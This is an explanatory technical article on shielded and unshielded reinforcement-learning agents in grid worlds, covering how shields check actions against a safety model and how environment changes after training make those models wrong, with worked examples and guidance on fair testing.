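# Shielded and unshielded reinforcement-learning agents when the environment changes after training

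## Agents, shields and environments that change after training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of its errors are dangerous, and it may still choose dangerous actions after training. A shield is a separate component that uses a description of the environment to check the agent's actions against a safety rule, and blocks or replaces those that fail. This description usually exists before the agent starts operating, so it may become inaccurate if someone later moves an obstacle or the floor freezes. Researchers often study this problem in grid worlds, which are small maps of square cells where every hazard and path is visible.

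### The agent on a small grid

An agent in a grid of three rows and four columns might start in C1 and have to reach C4, with lava in the two cells between them. The grid's layout is its arrangement of start, goal, walls and hazards.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | |
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | start | lava | lava | goal |

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. On this grid, a state is the cell the agent occupies, so there are twelve states. The actions are up, down, left, right and stop. Each move leads to the neighbouring cell with probability 1, or leaves the agent in place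 if it runs into the outer wall. The rewards are 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 for every time step, the values that Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) used on slightly larger grids in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. An episode ends at the goal or in the lava.

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, stores a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry:

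Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the entry. Jin and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and α to 0.1. Suppose all entries start at 0 and the agent, while exploring, steps down from B2 into the lava. It receives −50 for the collision and −1 for the step, so the entry for "down in B2" drops to 0.1 × (−51) = −5.1. The same formula spreads value backwards from the goal, cell by cell. After enough episodes, the entries for B2 settle at about 46.0 for right, 44.6 for stop, 43.1 for up and for left, and −51 for down.

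A greedy policy takes the action with the highest entry in each state. From C1, it goes up, right three times and then down, following the edge of the lava in five moves. Once training has ended and the table is no longer updated, the policy is fixed. It takes the same action in each state even if the grid changes.

### What a shield does at each step

The unsafe states here are C2 and C3. The safety rule forbids the agent to enter them, and each entry is a safety violation. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as a set of safe states and call a run safe if every state in it belongs to that set. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield as a function that assigns 1 to every safe state-action pair and 0 to every unsafe pair.

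The sorting needs a safety model, a statement of which states are unsafe and where each action leads. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, derive from such a model the risk of each action. Risk is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes the action and follows the safest possible course afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) × [lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′]

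The sum runs over all states s′ that the action can lead to, and P(s, a)(s′) is the probability of reaching each. The shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold the user picks.

When the agent is in B2, down has risk 1 and the other four actions have risk 0. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions (up, left, right and stop) before it chooses. A greedy agent then picks right, which has the highest Q-value of the four. A post-shield checks the action after the agent chooses. It lets right through unchanged, but if the agent picks down, because it is exploring or its Q-values are wrong, the post-shield substitutes a fallback action. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the fallback. It can be a fixed safe action such as braking, which would keep the agent in B2, or the safe action with the highest Q-value, which would move it to B3.

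If the middle row becomes slippery, a move left or right ends one cell lower with probability 0.1. Moving right from B2 then carries a risk of 0.1, because a slip lands the agent in the lava at C2, but an agent that reaches B3 can stop there and avoid the lava for good. A threshold of 0.05 blocks the five-move route and forces a seven-move detour through the top row. A threshold of 0.1 allows the shorter route but does not cap the risk of the whole walk. The agent can slip into the lava from B2 or, if it survives that move, from B3, so the total risk is 0.19. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) work through a similar thought experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and accept this result. They consider the alternative, policies that track the risks an agent has already survived, hard to compute and prone to excessive caution.

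Sometimes no action stays below the threshold. The pre-shield of Pranger and Könighofer then allows only the least risky ones.

### Where shields came from

Roderick Bloem and three co-authors proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), although Könighofer and colleagues credit another 2017 paper, *Shield Synthesis*, with the first shields for reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model that has to cover everything the real environment might do. Their rules could refer to time as well as place. On a nine-by-nine grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or standing on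 a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On a second grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. The shields took 2 and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively, and only the agents without a shield collected negative rewards.

They called the two forms preemptive and post-posed shielding. They wrote that the "big advantage" of the post-posed form is that it works on a finished agent with a fixed policy, even if that agent has no access to the shield. The main downside they named is the need for some approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argued that this need is unavoidable where safety depends on the state of the environment.

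Eight years later, two of the same researchers, Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, reviewed shielding with three colleagues in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. They describe shields as moving from computer games into robotics and autonomous driving. They list two main advantages: an agent with an absolute shield never breaks the rule, in training or in use, and it often needs fewer samples to learn because it wastes none on disasters. They also warn that a shield for a large environment is hard to compute and that a strict shield may keep the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy. Their remaining reservation applies directly to changed environments, because the guarantees hold relative to the model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. One open question in the paper's conclusion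 is how to maintain guarantees in "an inherently uncertain and changing world".

### Three separate questions about safety

Claims that a shield "works" can answer any of three questions, and results on one say little about the others.

Most experiments on shields test whether the agent is safe while it learns. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent slid off course with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents committed only a few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

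An agent trained with a shield may be unsafe without it, even in the same environment, because it may have learned to rely on the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the agent for each action that a post-shield has to correct, but found no guarantee that the final policy would be free of such actions. They also considered giving the unsafe action the reward earned by its replacement, in which case the agent never has to learn to avoid the unsafe action. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training. In the experiments of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a pre-shield outperformed agents that received a post-shield only after training, possibly because the latter had learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then kept interrupting.

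*Is it safe afterwards, in a changed environment?* A good record on the first two questions can be misleading here, because the shield relied on a model of the environment as it was before the change. For example, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues improves during training as the agent gathers data, and they want safety throughout, including during data collection. But they assume a static environment, so their results don't show whether the agent would stay safe if the environment changed later.

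A changed environment may come from the same distribution as the training environment or from a different one. *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments* (2024) distinguishes these two cases from a third, in which the test environment is identical to the training environment. A new grid from the generator that produced the training grids comes from the same distribution, but a grid with ice comes from a different one if no training grid had ice. Success on new grids from the same generator does not show that an agent or a learned shield can cope with ice.

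### What each change makes false

For a shield, the useful way to sort changes is by the part of the safety model they contradict. Jin and colleagues define a safety model that contains a transition relation, which lists the states each action can lead to, and a sequence of safe sets, one for each time step.

Suppose first that lava appears in B3. Every action still leads where it did, so the transition relation remains correct, but the safe sets wrongly include B3. The model assigns risk 0 to going right from B2, down from A3 or left from B4, when the real risk of each is now 1. Jin and colleagues made this kind of change when they placed new obstacles across the path their agent had learned. Moving a hazard produces two errors. The model labels the hazard's new cell as safe, which can cause a violation, and its old cell as unsafe, which at most makes the agent take a detour.

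If the lava stays in place but ice covers the top row and carries the agent two cells in the direction it moves, the shield's list of unsafe states is still correct, but its model of the transitions is wrong. Moving down from A3 now leads to the lava in C3, while the model predicts a safe arrival in B3. A milder change would alter only the probabilities, for example by raising the chance of slipping from 0.1 to 0.3. The difference matters for shields that learn. Brorholt and colleagues estimate transition probabilities from experience but take as given which states each action can reach. Such a model could accommodate new probabilities, but not a two-cell slide, which would need a transition that the model does not contain.

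A gate that opens partway through a run makes the safe set depend on the time step. Suppose B3 is a gate that was open throughout training but now stays shut until the fifth time step, and the agent collides if it walks into the shut gate. The fixed policy arrives on its third move, while the gate is still shut. The old schedule of safe sets is now wrong, because B3 should be missing from the early sets and present in the later ones. Jin and colleagues tested a gate that opens at the third time step. A model with a single safe set for all times cannot represent either gate. Its designer has to treat the gate as always open, which is dangerous, or as always shut, which is safe but gives up the route.

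General classifications of change in reinforcement learning use different categories. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies changes by the component of the Markov decision process they affect, and counts obstacles that start to move as a change in transition dynamics. That makes sense if the state includes the obstacles' positions, but if the state is only the agent's own cell, their movement changes the safe sets at every step.

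Some changes in these classifications leave the safety model correct. In the taxonomy's example of a reward change, the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1. This might lead a learning agent to hit obstacles more often, but it would not affect a shield whose rule does not depend on reward. In another example, the agent's field of view shifts by one cell. If the shield takes the agent's position from the same faulty observation, it will apply a correct model to the wrong cell. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark for agents that must withstand such changes, adds delays between a decision and its execution. With a one-step delay, a shield could approve "down" for an agent in A2, where it is harmless, and the agent could carry it out in B2.

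## How grid-world tests change the environment

To test whether an agent or its shield copes with a changed environment, researchers train the agent on one grid and run it on another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early test of this kind, the lava world, and later tests follow its pattern.

### The lava world

The agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid with five rows and seven columns, and the goal is in the top-right corner. All lava lies in columns 3 to 5. The layout stays the same throughout training. In each test episode, the program picks one of two other layouts at random. The suite's source code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, contains all three:

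| Columns 3 to 5 of row | Training layout | Upper test layout | Lower test layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (start in A1, goal in A7) | lava | lava | free |
| **B** | free | lava | free |
| **C** | free | free | free |
| **D** | free | free | lava |
| **E** | lava | free | lava |

Leike and colleagues describe the free rows as a bridge over a lava lake. The bridge shifts by one cell between training and test. The rewards are the same as in the earlier three-by-four example (50 for the goal, −50 for the lava, −1 per step), but an episode ends after at most 100 steps.

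The shortest route in training runs along row B, takes eight moves and earns a total reward (return) of 42. On the upper test layout, the same route enters the lava at B3 on the third move and earns a return of −53. On the lower layout, the route is still safe, although the agent could now walk straight along row A in six moves. Row C is free in all three layouts. An agent that used it in training would need ten moves instead of eight and would pass both tests.

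Leike and colleagues accept two ways of passing the test. The agent can sense the lava and steer around it, or it can learn a cautious route that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training layout. The cautious agent can pass without noticing that anything has changed, so passing doesn't show that an agent detected the change.

The researchers tested two learning algorithms that use small neural networks. Rainbow estimates the value of each action, much as Q-learning does with its table, and A2C adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The researchers trained each algorithm for a million time steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The agents saw the whole grid, with one number for each cell. On the test layouts, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, compared with a best possible average of 42. Some agents ran straight at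 the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, called the suite's results unsurprising because nobody had designed these agents to solve such problems.

Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training layout for the lava world. They argue that if the agent had trained on many variants, the test layouts would essentially belong to the training distribution, and passing would not require very strong generalisation.

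Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the suite's code as archived, with no changes for almost four years, but researchers still use the environments. Jin and colleagues ran their shield experiments on them in 2025, and Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted them to text for language models. They showed four models the grid and the available actions, without explaining the goal or the rewards. The lava world was the hardest of the suite's four robustness environments, in which the visible reward matches what the designers want. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12 and the best model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged −6.54, against a maximum of roughly 40. In one episode, GPT-5-mini's reasoning wrongly placed it at the gap, and it moved up while it was still beneath the lava. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2017, because the models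 had no training on the grid and their episodes stopped after 50 steps.

### The tester's choices

The lava world changes only the position of the hazards. Other tests add an obstacle or a gate, as Jin and colleagues did, or change how the agent moves, as on the slippery ice of the Frozen Lake grid. A result for one kind of change may not hold for another. In the grid-world experiments of *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, the ranking of three learning algorithms depended on which part of the environment changed. Under its taxonomy, obstacles that move one cell per step by a fixed rule do not change the environment, but it does change if they start to move two cells or at random.

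The tester also decides what the agent can see. Jin and colleagues' agent observes only its own coordinates. In cell B2 it gets the same input whether cell B3 is free or full of lava, so a fixed policy without memory has to treat the two cases alike. Any protection must come from the shield or from a route that happens to avoid the new hazard. An agent that sees the whole grid could react to the change, but the agents tested in 2017 saw the new lava and still failed. A shield that read the same grid and blocked every move into a cell marked as lava would have kept them out.

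When training uses many layouts instead of one, the test layouts can come from a familiar distribution. Tests of learned shields on unseen 5-by-5 lava grids are closer to this kind of test. They are legitimate, but a shield that has learned from hundreds of lava grids has had preparation that the agents in the lava world did not get.

In the lava world, learning stops before the test. If learning continues during the test, the tester can also measure how quickly the agent recovers, though the agent may enter the hazard several times while it relearns. The distinction is less clear for an agent with memory, such as Çağatan and Zhao's language models, which had access to the last four steps. Such an agent can use recent experience to adjust its behaviour even if its network stays the same, and *A Unified Taxonomy* counts this as adaptation.

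Finally, the tester must decide whether to give the shield the new layout, leave it with the old one, or make it detect the change while the agent acts. This choice alone can determine the result.

### One agent with an old and a new map

Suppose an agent that observes only its coordinates has learned the route along row B and now faces the upper test layout with a post-shield. It moves down to B1 and right to B2, then picks right again.

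If the shield still uses the training layout, it allows the move and the agent enters the lava, but a shield loaded with the new layout blocks the move. Loading the new layout reduces the share of episodes with a violation from 100% to zero, with the same policy, grid and shield program in both cases.

However, the new map does not get the agent to the goal. If the fallback action is to stop, as Jin and colleagues' version of the gridworlds allows, the agent keeps picking right and the shield keeps blocking it until the episode ends after 100 steps with a return of −100. If the shield instead substitutes the safe action with the highest Q-value, the actions up, left and down are tied, because each would have left the agent seven moves from the goal in the training layout. Up and left lead straight back to B2 on the next move, but down can lead along row C to the goal, for a total of ten moves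 and a return of 40.

On the lower test layout, the two shields produce the same result. The route along row B is safe, neither shield intervenes, and the agent arrives in eight moves. A tester who used only this layout might conclude that an outdated shield does no harm.

### A fair comparison

At least four agents are needed to separate the effect of having a shield from the effect of having the new map. The outcomes in this table are for the upper test layout, with the same agent as before:

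| Agent | Policy learned on | Shield's map | Outcome | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, unshielded | old layout | no shield | lava on the third move, return −53 | how dangerous the change is for the policy |
| Fixed, with outdated shield | old layout | old layout | lava on the third move, return −53 | what the shield is worth if nobody updates it |
| Fixed, with updated shield | old layout | new layout | no violation; goal (40) or time-out (−100) | what the new map adds |
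| Retrained, unshielded | new layout | no shield | goal in ten moves, return 40, once it has learned the route | whether learning again would have been enough |

The agents with outdated and updated shields differ only in the map their shields use, so any difference between their results comes from the map. A study that compares only an unshielded agent with one that has an updated shield can't show whether the shielded agent did better because it had a shield or because only it had access to the new layout. Jin and colleagues used two baselines, an agent without a shield and one whose shield replaces every unsafe action with a given fallback. The second baseline helps isolate the effect of the choice of replacement action, but it does not measure the effect of an outdated map.

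The three fixed agents should share the same trained policy, and all four should face the same test layouts and time limit. Otherwise, the effect of a lucky training run could be mistaken for the effect of a good shield. The test should also count the retrained agent's violations during retraining, because that agent may have entered the lava many times before it found row C. Its final score also shows whether the goal can be reached. If even a well-trained agent can't reach it, the new layout may have no safe route, in which case the shield didn't cause the time-out.

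### What to count

In the lava world, every episode ends at the goal, in the lava or at the time limit, so the shares of goals, violations and time-outs add up to 100%. In grids where contact with a hazard does not end the episode, the tester should report both the total number of entries into unsafe states and the share of episodes with at least one. The total alone does not distinguish ten entries in one episode from one entry in each of ten episodes.

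A time-out is not a violation, because the agent never entered an unsafe state. It may still be a serious task failure, as when a delivery robot waits forever in front of a moved shelf. Counting time-outs as violations would hide what the updated shield achieved at B2, but leaving them out of the results would make an agent that stops moving look perfect.

The return cannot replace these counts. In the lava world, an agent that walks into the lava on its third move scores −53, which is better than the −100 it would score by standing still for the whole episode. Averages are even harder to interpret. Rainbow's −72.5 could come from an agent that entered the lava on the third move in 59% of episodes and timed out in the rest, or from one that never touched the lava, timed out in 81% of episodes and earned 42 in the others. In Çağatan and Zhao's experiment, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −54.67,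 which is lower than the −50 for timing out at the 50-step limit. If the other rewards were those of the original suite, the model must have entered the lava in some episodes, but the average doesn't show how many.

Interventions are the steps at which the shield blocks or replaces an action. Their count measures how much of the behaviour is due to the shield, not how many accidents the shield prevented. With stopping as the fallback, the agent in B2 triggers 98 interventions in one episode, all for the same move. The outdated shield never intervenes in the episode where the agent enters the lava. The count is more useful when split into justified and unjustified interventions by checking each blocked action against the real layout. On the lower test layout, for example, an outdated shield would wrongly block a move into the cells in row A that used to contain lava.

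### What zero violations proves

Suppose a shielded agent completes 1,000 test episodes without a violation. If the true probability of a violation in one episode is p, and the episodes are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The record is therefore consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that ran 100 such episodes a day would have an accident roughly every three days. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

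Independent test episodes are hard to get on small grids. In the lava world, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state can produce only two different test episodes, one for each layout, so running each 500 times adds no information. If both episodes are safe, the agent is proven safe on these two layouts, but repeating them provides no evidence about its safety on a third.

If a researcher trains ten agents and tests each one 100 times, the 1,000 episodes come from only ten training runs. If none of the ten agents commits a violation, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a newly trained agent has at least one violation in such a test is about 26%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26. Leike and colleagues discarded their worst runs to reduce variance, but that would be a mistake here because those runs may be the ones with violations. Even a large sample with no runs discarded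 covers only the kinds of change in the test, and Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

### MiniGrid, NovGrid and newer suites

Researchers can run such a test with MiniGrid, a widely used library of grid worlds that other suites, such as MiniGridSafe, build on. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Dist Shift* describes two slightly different MiniGrid versions of DeepMind's lava world, one for training and one for testing. EnvPool, a library for running many environments in parallel, includes both versions.

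Unlike the agent in the original, the MiniGrid agent turns left, turns right or moves forward, and it sees a seven-by-seven window of cells. A shield therefore has to track the agent's direction as well as its position. As long as the hazards don't move, turning is a safe fallback because it keeps the agent in the same cell. An agent that reaches the goal receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps), and one that fails receives 0. Entering lava and running out of time therefore give the same reward, so the tester has to record separately how each episode ended.

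*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends MiniGrid so that the environment changes in the middle of a run. The user chooses an episode, and from then on the program builds the grid with different rules. The agent isn't told about the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that the agent can't observe the change directly and has to experience it.

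NovGrid comes with 11 sample changes, several of which would be useful for testing shields. One makes lava harmless, so an outdated shield would keep blocking a route that has become safe. Another moves the agent two cells forward instead of one, and a third makes the results of its actions random. Either would make the shield's model of where actions lead inaccurate. None of the samples adds or moves a hazard, so a researcher who wants to test that has to write the new grid, using a template NovGrid provides.

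Balloch and colleagues demonstrated NovGrid with a locked door on a six-by-six grid. The agent trained for 500,000 time steps with PPO, a common deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then the environment changed so that a different key opened the door. Before any new learning, the agent scored 0.05, while an agent acting at random always scored 0. It reached 0.22 after one episode of learning and settled at around 0.8 after about 300,000 more steps. Only the 0.05 score describes a fixed policy. NovGrid has no built-in count of violations, so anyone using it to test shields would have to add one.

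More recent suites cover a wider range of changes. *A Unified Taxonomy* reports that Robust-Gymnasium (2025) disturbs the agent's observations, rewards and actions, as well as the environment itself, and that it exposed substantial weaknesses in all the learning methods its creators tested. The taxonomy adds a score for agents that keep learning, which combines performance before and after the change with the speed and extent of recovery. It reports the immediate loss in performance separately. A fixed policy with a fixed shield has no recovery to score, so the immediate loss is the relevant measure.

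## Why a fixed policy enters a new hazard

An agent that observes only its own coordinates can't react to new lava, so a fixed policy follows its old route into it. An agent that sees the whole map could turn away in time, but only if it learned during training to avoid lava it sees.

### One step into new lava

In the training layout of the lava world, lava covers columns 3 to 5 of rows A and E, and the goal is in A7. Suppose the agent has learned the route along row B with a table of Q-values. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the goal pay 1, lava −1 and ordinary steps nothing. Pranger and Könighofer use the same two rewards on their lava grid. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent can only move up, down, left or right. After training, someone puts lava in B4. The agent arrives in B3 with these values:

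| Action in B3 | Learned value | Result before the change | Result now |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.99^4 = 0.961 | goal in five moves | lava |
| down | 0.99^6 = 0.941 | goal in seven moves | goal in seven moves |
| left | 0.99^6 = 0.941 | goal in seven moves | goal in nine moves at best |
| up | −1 | lava | lava |

The agent moves right and enters the lava. A fixed policy repeats this in every episode because the value 0.961 is correct for the old layout and nothing updates it.

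With learning switched on and a learning rate of 0.1, the first entry into B4 corrects the value:

0.961 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.765

This is below 0.941, so the agent turns away from B4 the next time it stands in B3. It had to enter the lava once to learn this, and it may enter it again, because the table records the danger under "right in B3", not under the cell B4. If the agent detours through C4, the value of "up in C4" is still 0.961, tied with "right in C4", and moving up leads into the same lava from below.

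The number of times the agent enters the lava also depends on the length of the detour. After n entries from B3, the value of moving right is −1 + 1.961 × 0.9^n, or 0.765, 0.588 and 0.429 after one, two and three entries. On a larger grid where the only detour took 70 moves, the detour would have a value of about 0.5, so the agent would enter the lava three times before it preferred the detour.

### When the agent can see the lava

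A neural network that receives the whole map gets a different input as soon as B4 turns to lava, so it can avoid the cell. Whether it does depends on what varied during training. With a single training layout, the input for each lava cell is the same at every step, so the network can predict rewards from the agent's position alone and has no need to learn to use the lava cells. This may be why the agents that Leike and colleagues tested in 2017 ran into lava that was present in their input.

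*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured how much variety an agent needs in training. The agents moved through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. They trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes at three levels of difficulty and were tested on unseen mazes from the same generator. The best agents reached the optimal reward on the training mazes in all cases. On the test mazes, the reward rose with the number of training mazes and fell with difficulty, and agents trained on only ten mazes did badly at every level.

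In a second experiment, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with a probability of up to 0.5. At 0.5, an object's appearance gives no clue to its value, so an agent can do well only by memorising individual mazes. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still came close to the optimal training reward. An agent can therefore avoid every hazard in its training layouts without having learned what a hazard looks like.

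Adding noise to the old layouts is a poor substitute for new ones. Zhang and colleagues tried random starting positions and "sticky" actions, which make the agent repeat its previous action with probability 0.25. Neither reliably prevented or revealed overfitting.

Studies of video games from the same period measured how many training levels agents need to perform well on new ones. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often lower than a random policy on others. Training on four levels helped only marginally. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels of the game CoinRun, and a noticeable gap between training and test performance even with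 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents need up to 10,000 levels per game. These studies measured reward, not violations, and in the last two, the test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels.

Roboticists use a similar remedy called domain randomisation, in which they vary the simulator during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. It proposes a pessimistic version and claims provable safety guarantees when a policy moves from the simulator to a real robot.

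A network also spreads each lesson further than a table does. This can help, because one accident may teach the agent to avoid lava everywhere, but it can also teach the wrong lesson. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analysed actions that fail in every state the agent has visited but are needed in a state s* that it has not reached yet. If the network represents s* similarly to the visited states, each failure also lowers the action's probability in s*. For a simplified network with fixed features and n actions, they prove that after T updates

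π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where K adds up the downward pushes from all T updates. They observed the effect in Craftax, a survival game on a grid with 43 actions. The probability of descending a staircase started at 1/43, or about 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, even in places where descending was the right move. An agent that relearns after a change could make a similar mistake. Several accidents on moving right might make it reluctant to move right where the path is clear.

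### What shielded training leaves in the policy

A shield that stops every dangerous action also prevents the agent from learning by experience that those actions are dangerous. With a pre-shield and a Q-table, a blocked action's entry keeps its starting value because the agent never tries the action. If entries start at 0 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, this may do no harm, since the actions on the way to the goal soon have higher values. But if each step gives a reward of -1 and the goal gives 0, every action the agent has tried ends up with a negative value. The blocked action, still at 0, then has the highest value, so the agent takes it as soon as the shield is removed.

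Experiments with the game Snake show the dependence in trained networks. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents trained with and without a shield that blocked corridors where the risk of a collision was too high. Each agent steered one snake against another. The frozen policies then played 1,000 games each on the same map. With the shield off, the agent trained without it won 870 games, and the agent trained with it won 698. With the shield on, all agents won between 906 and 925 games and never lost through a collision.

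The researchers also tried to teach the agents about the danger directly by subtracting 100 points for each action the shield blocked. Wins without the shield rose to 776 for the agent trained with a strict shield and 741 for the one trained with a lenient shield, still well below 870. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have come too early to be informative, because it applied to moves that could lead to a collision later rather than to the collision itself. Wins also depend on how fast a snake collects apples, but the researchers counted collisions separately during training, and the agent trained without a shield had fewer of those too. They concluded that the shield has to stay on after training.

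Action masks offer another test. Designers of game-playing agents usually mask out moves that the rules forbid, such as walking into a wall, and let the agent choose from the rest (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). A mask that also blocks dangerous moves works like a pre-shield. The Craftax masks of Zabounidis and colleagues work this way because they block steps into lava as well as useless actions such as crafting without materials.

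With the correct mask, the three types of network earned average returns of 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6. When the network's own predictions replaced that mask, all three averages fell to −0.9. Nobody had trained these networks to predict the mask, so an arbitrary mask may have contributed to the collapse. Craftax deducts 0.1 for each lost point of health, so −0.9 would fit an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing, but the damage could have come from lava, monsters or hunger.

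The networks' internal activity supports the explanation that masked agents learn little about danger. In agents trained with a mask, activity in states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 with activity in states where it was not. When Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the network to predict the mask, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and the best network earned 43.2 with its predicted mask, compared with 48.8 with the correct one. Predicting the mask restores performance by giving the agent a learned replacement for it, so the result doesn't show that the policy is safe without a mask.

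### Phasing the shield out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging results, from six grid tasks in which the agent has incomplete information. In one, a rover gets noisy readings of its position and battery level, and in another, the agent must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. The shield tracks every position the agent could be in and allows only actions that are safe from all of them. To build it, the researchers needed to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

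All shielded agents trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. After that, the researchers kept the shield on, switched it off at once, or phased it out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The violation counts below are averages over the six tasks for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
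|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The phase-out lets the agent experience the penalties for dangerous actions a few at a time, while the shield still catches most of its mistakes. The violation count during learning is low partly because of the shield. The five violations after learning are better evidence of what the policy has learned, because the probability that the shield is active has fallen to zero by then.

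Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, agents committed about half as many violations as agents that had never had one, whereas in Snake the shielded agents did worse than the unshielded ones. One difference is that the Snake policies were frozen when they lost the shield, while the agents of Carr and colleagues went on learning for thousands of episodes and committed 1,867 violations in the process. Also, unshielded agents learned Snake well, but in the six grid tasks they rarely found the goal and struggled to learn. Starting with a shield gave agents in these tasks early successes to build on.

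Carr and colleagues recommend switching a shield off when it is overly cautious and reaching an unsafe state would be unfortunate rather than critical. There were only five violations, but the agents that kept the shield had none.

### Removing the shield in a changed layout

The Snake and grid experiments removed the shield in the environment where the agent had trained. The Craftax agents faced randomly generated maps, but the generator and the rules stayed the same. None of the three studies moved a hazard or altered the agent's movement when it removed the shield, so they measure dependence on the shield, not the effect of a change in the environment.

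A test that removed the shield and also changed the layout would have to separate two causes of failure. The upper test layout of the lava world makes this fairly easy, because it keeps the old lava in row A and adds new lava in row B. If an agent trained with a shield walks into A3 without it, the agent has failed to learn a danger that was already present in training. If it walks into B3, it has followed a route that used to be safe. Running the same agent without its shield on the training layout would provide a check, since only the first kind of failure can occur there.

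Phasing out the shield is unlikely to help with new lava. According to Carr and colleagues, agents can learn to mimic the shield as it is phased out. A shield built for the old layout doesn't account for the new lava, so neither does an agent that mimics it. If new lava appears in B4, the old shield would still allow an agent in B3 to move right, and a policy that has learned to copy the shield would make that move.

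### Training policies to withstand change

The best argument for doing without an updated shield is that training can prepare a policy for change. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) trained an unshielded simulated robot to avoid hazards, then changed its mass and friction. The robot receives a penalty for touching a hazard, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total penalty stays within a budget, so occasional contact is acceptable.

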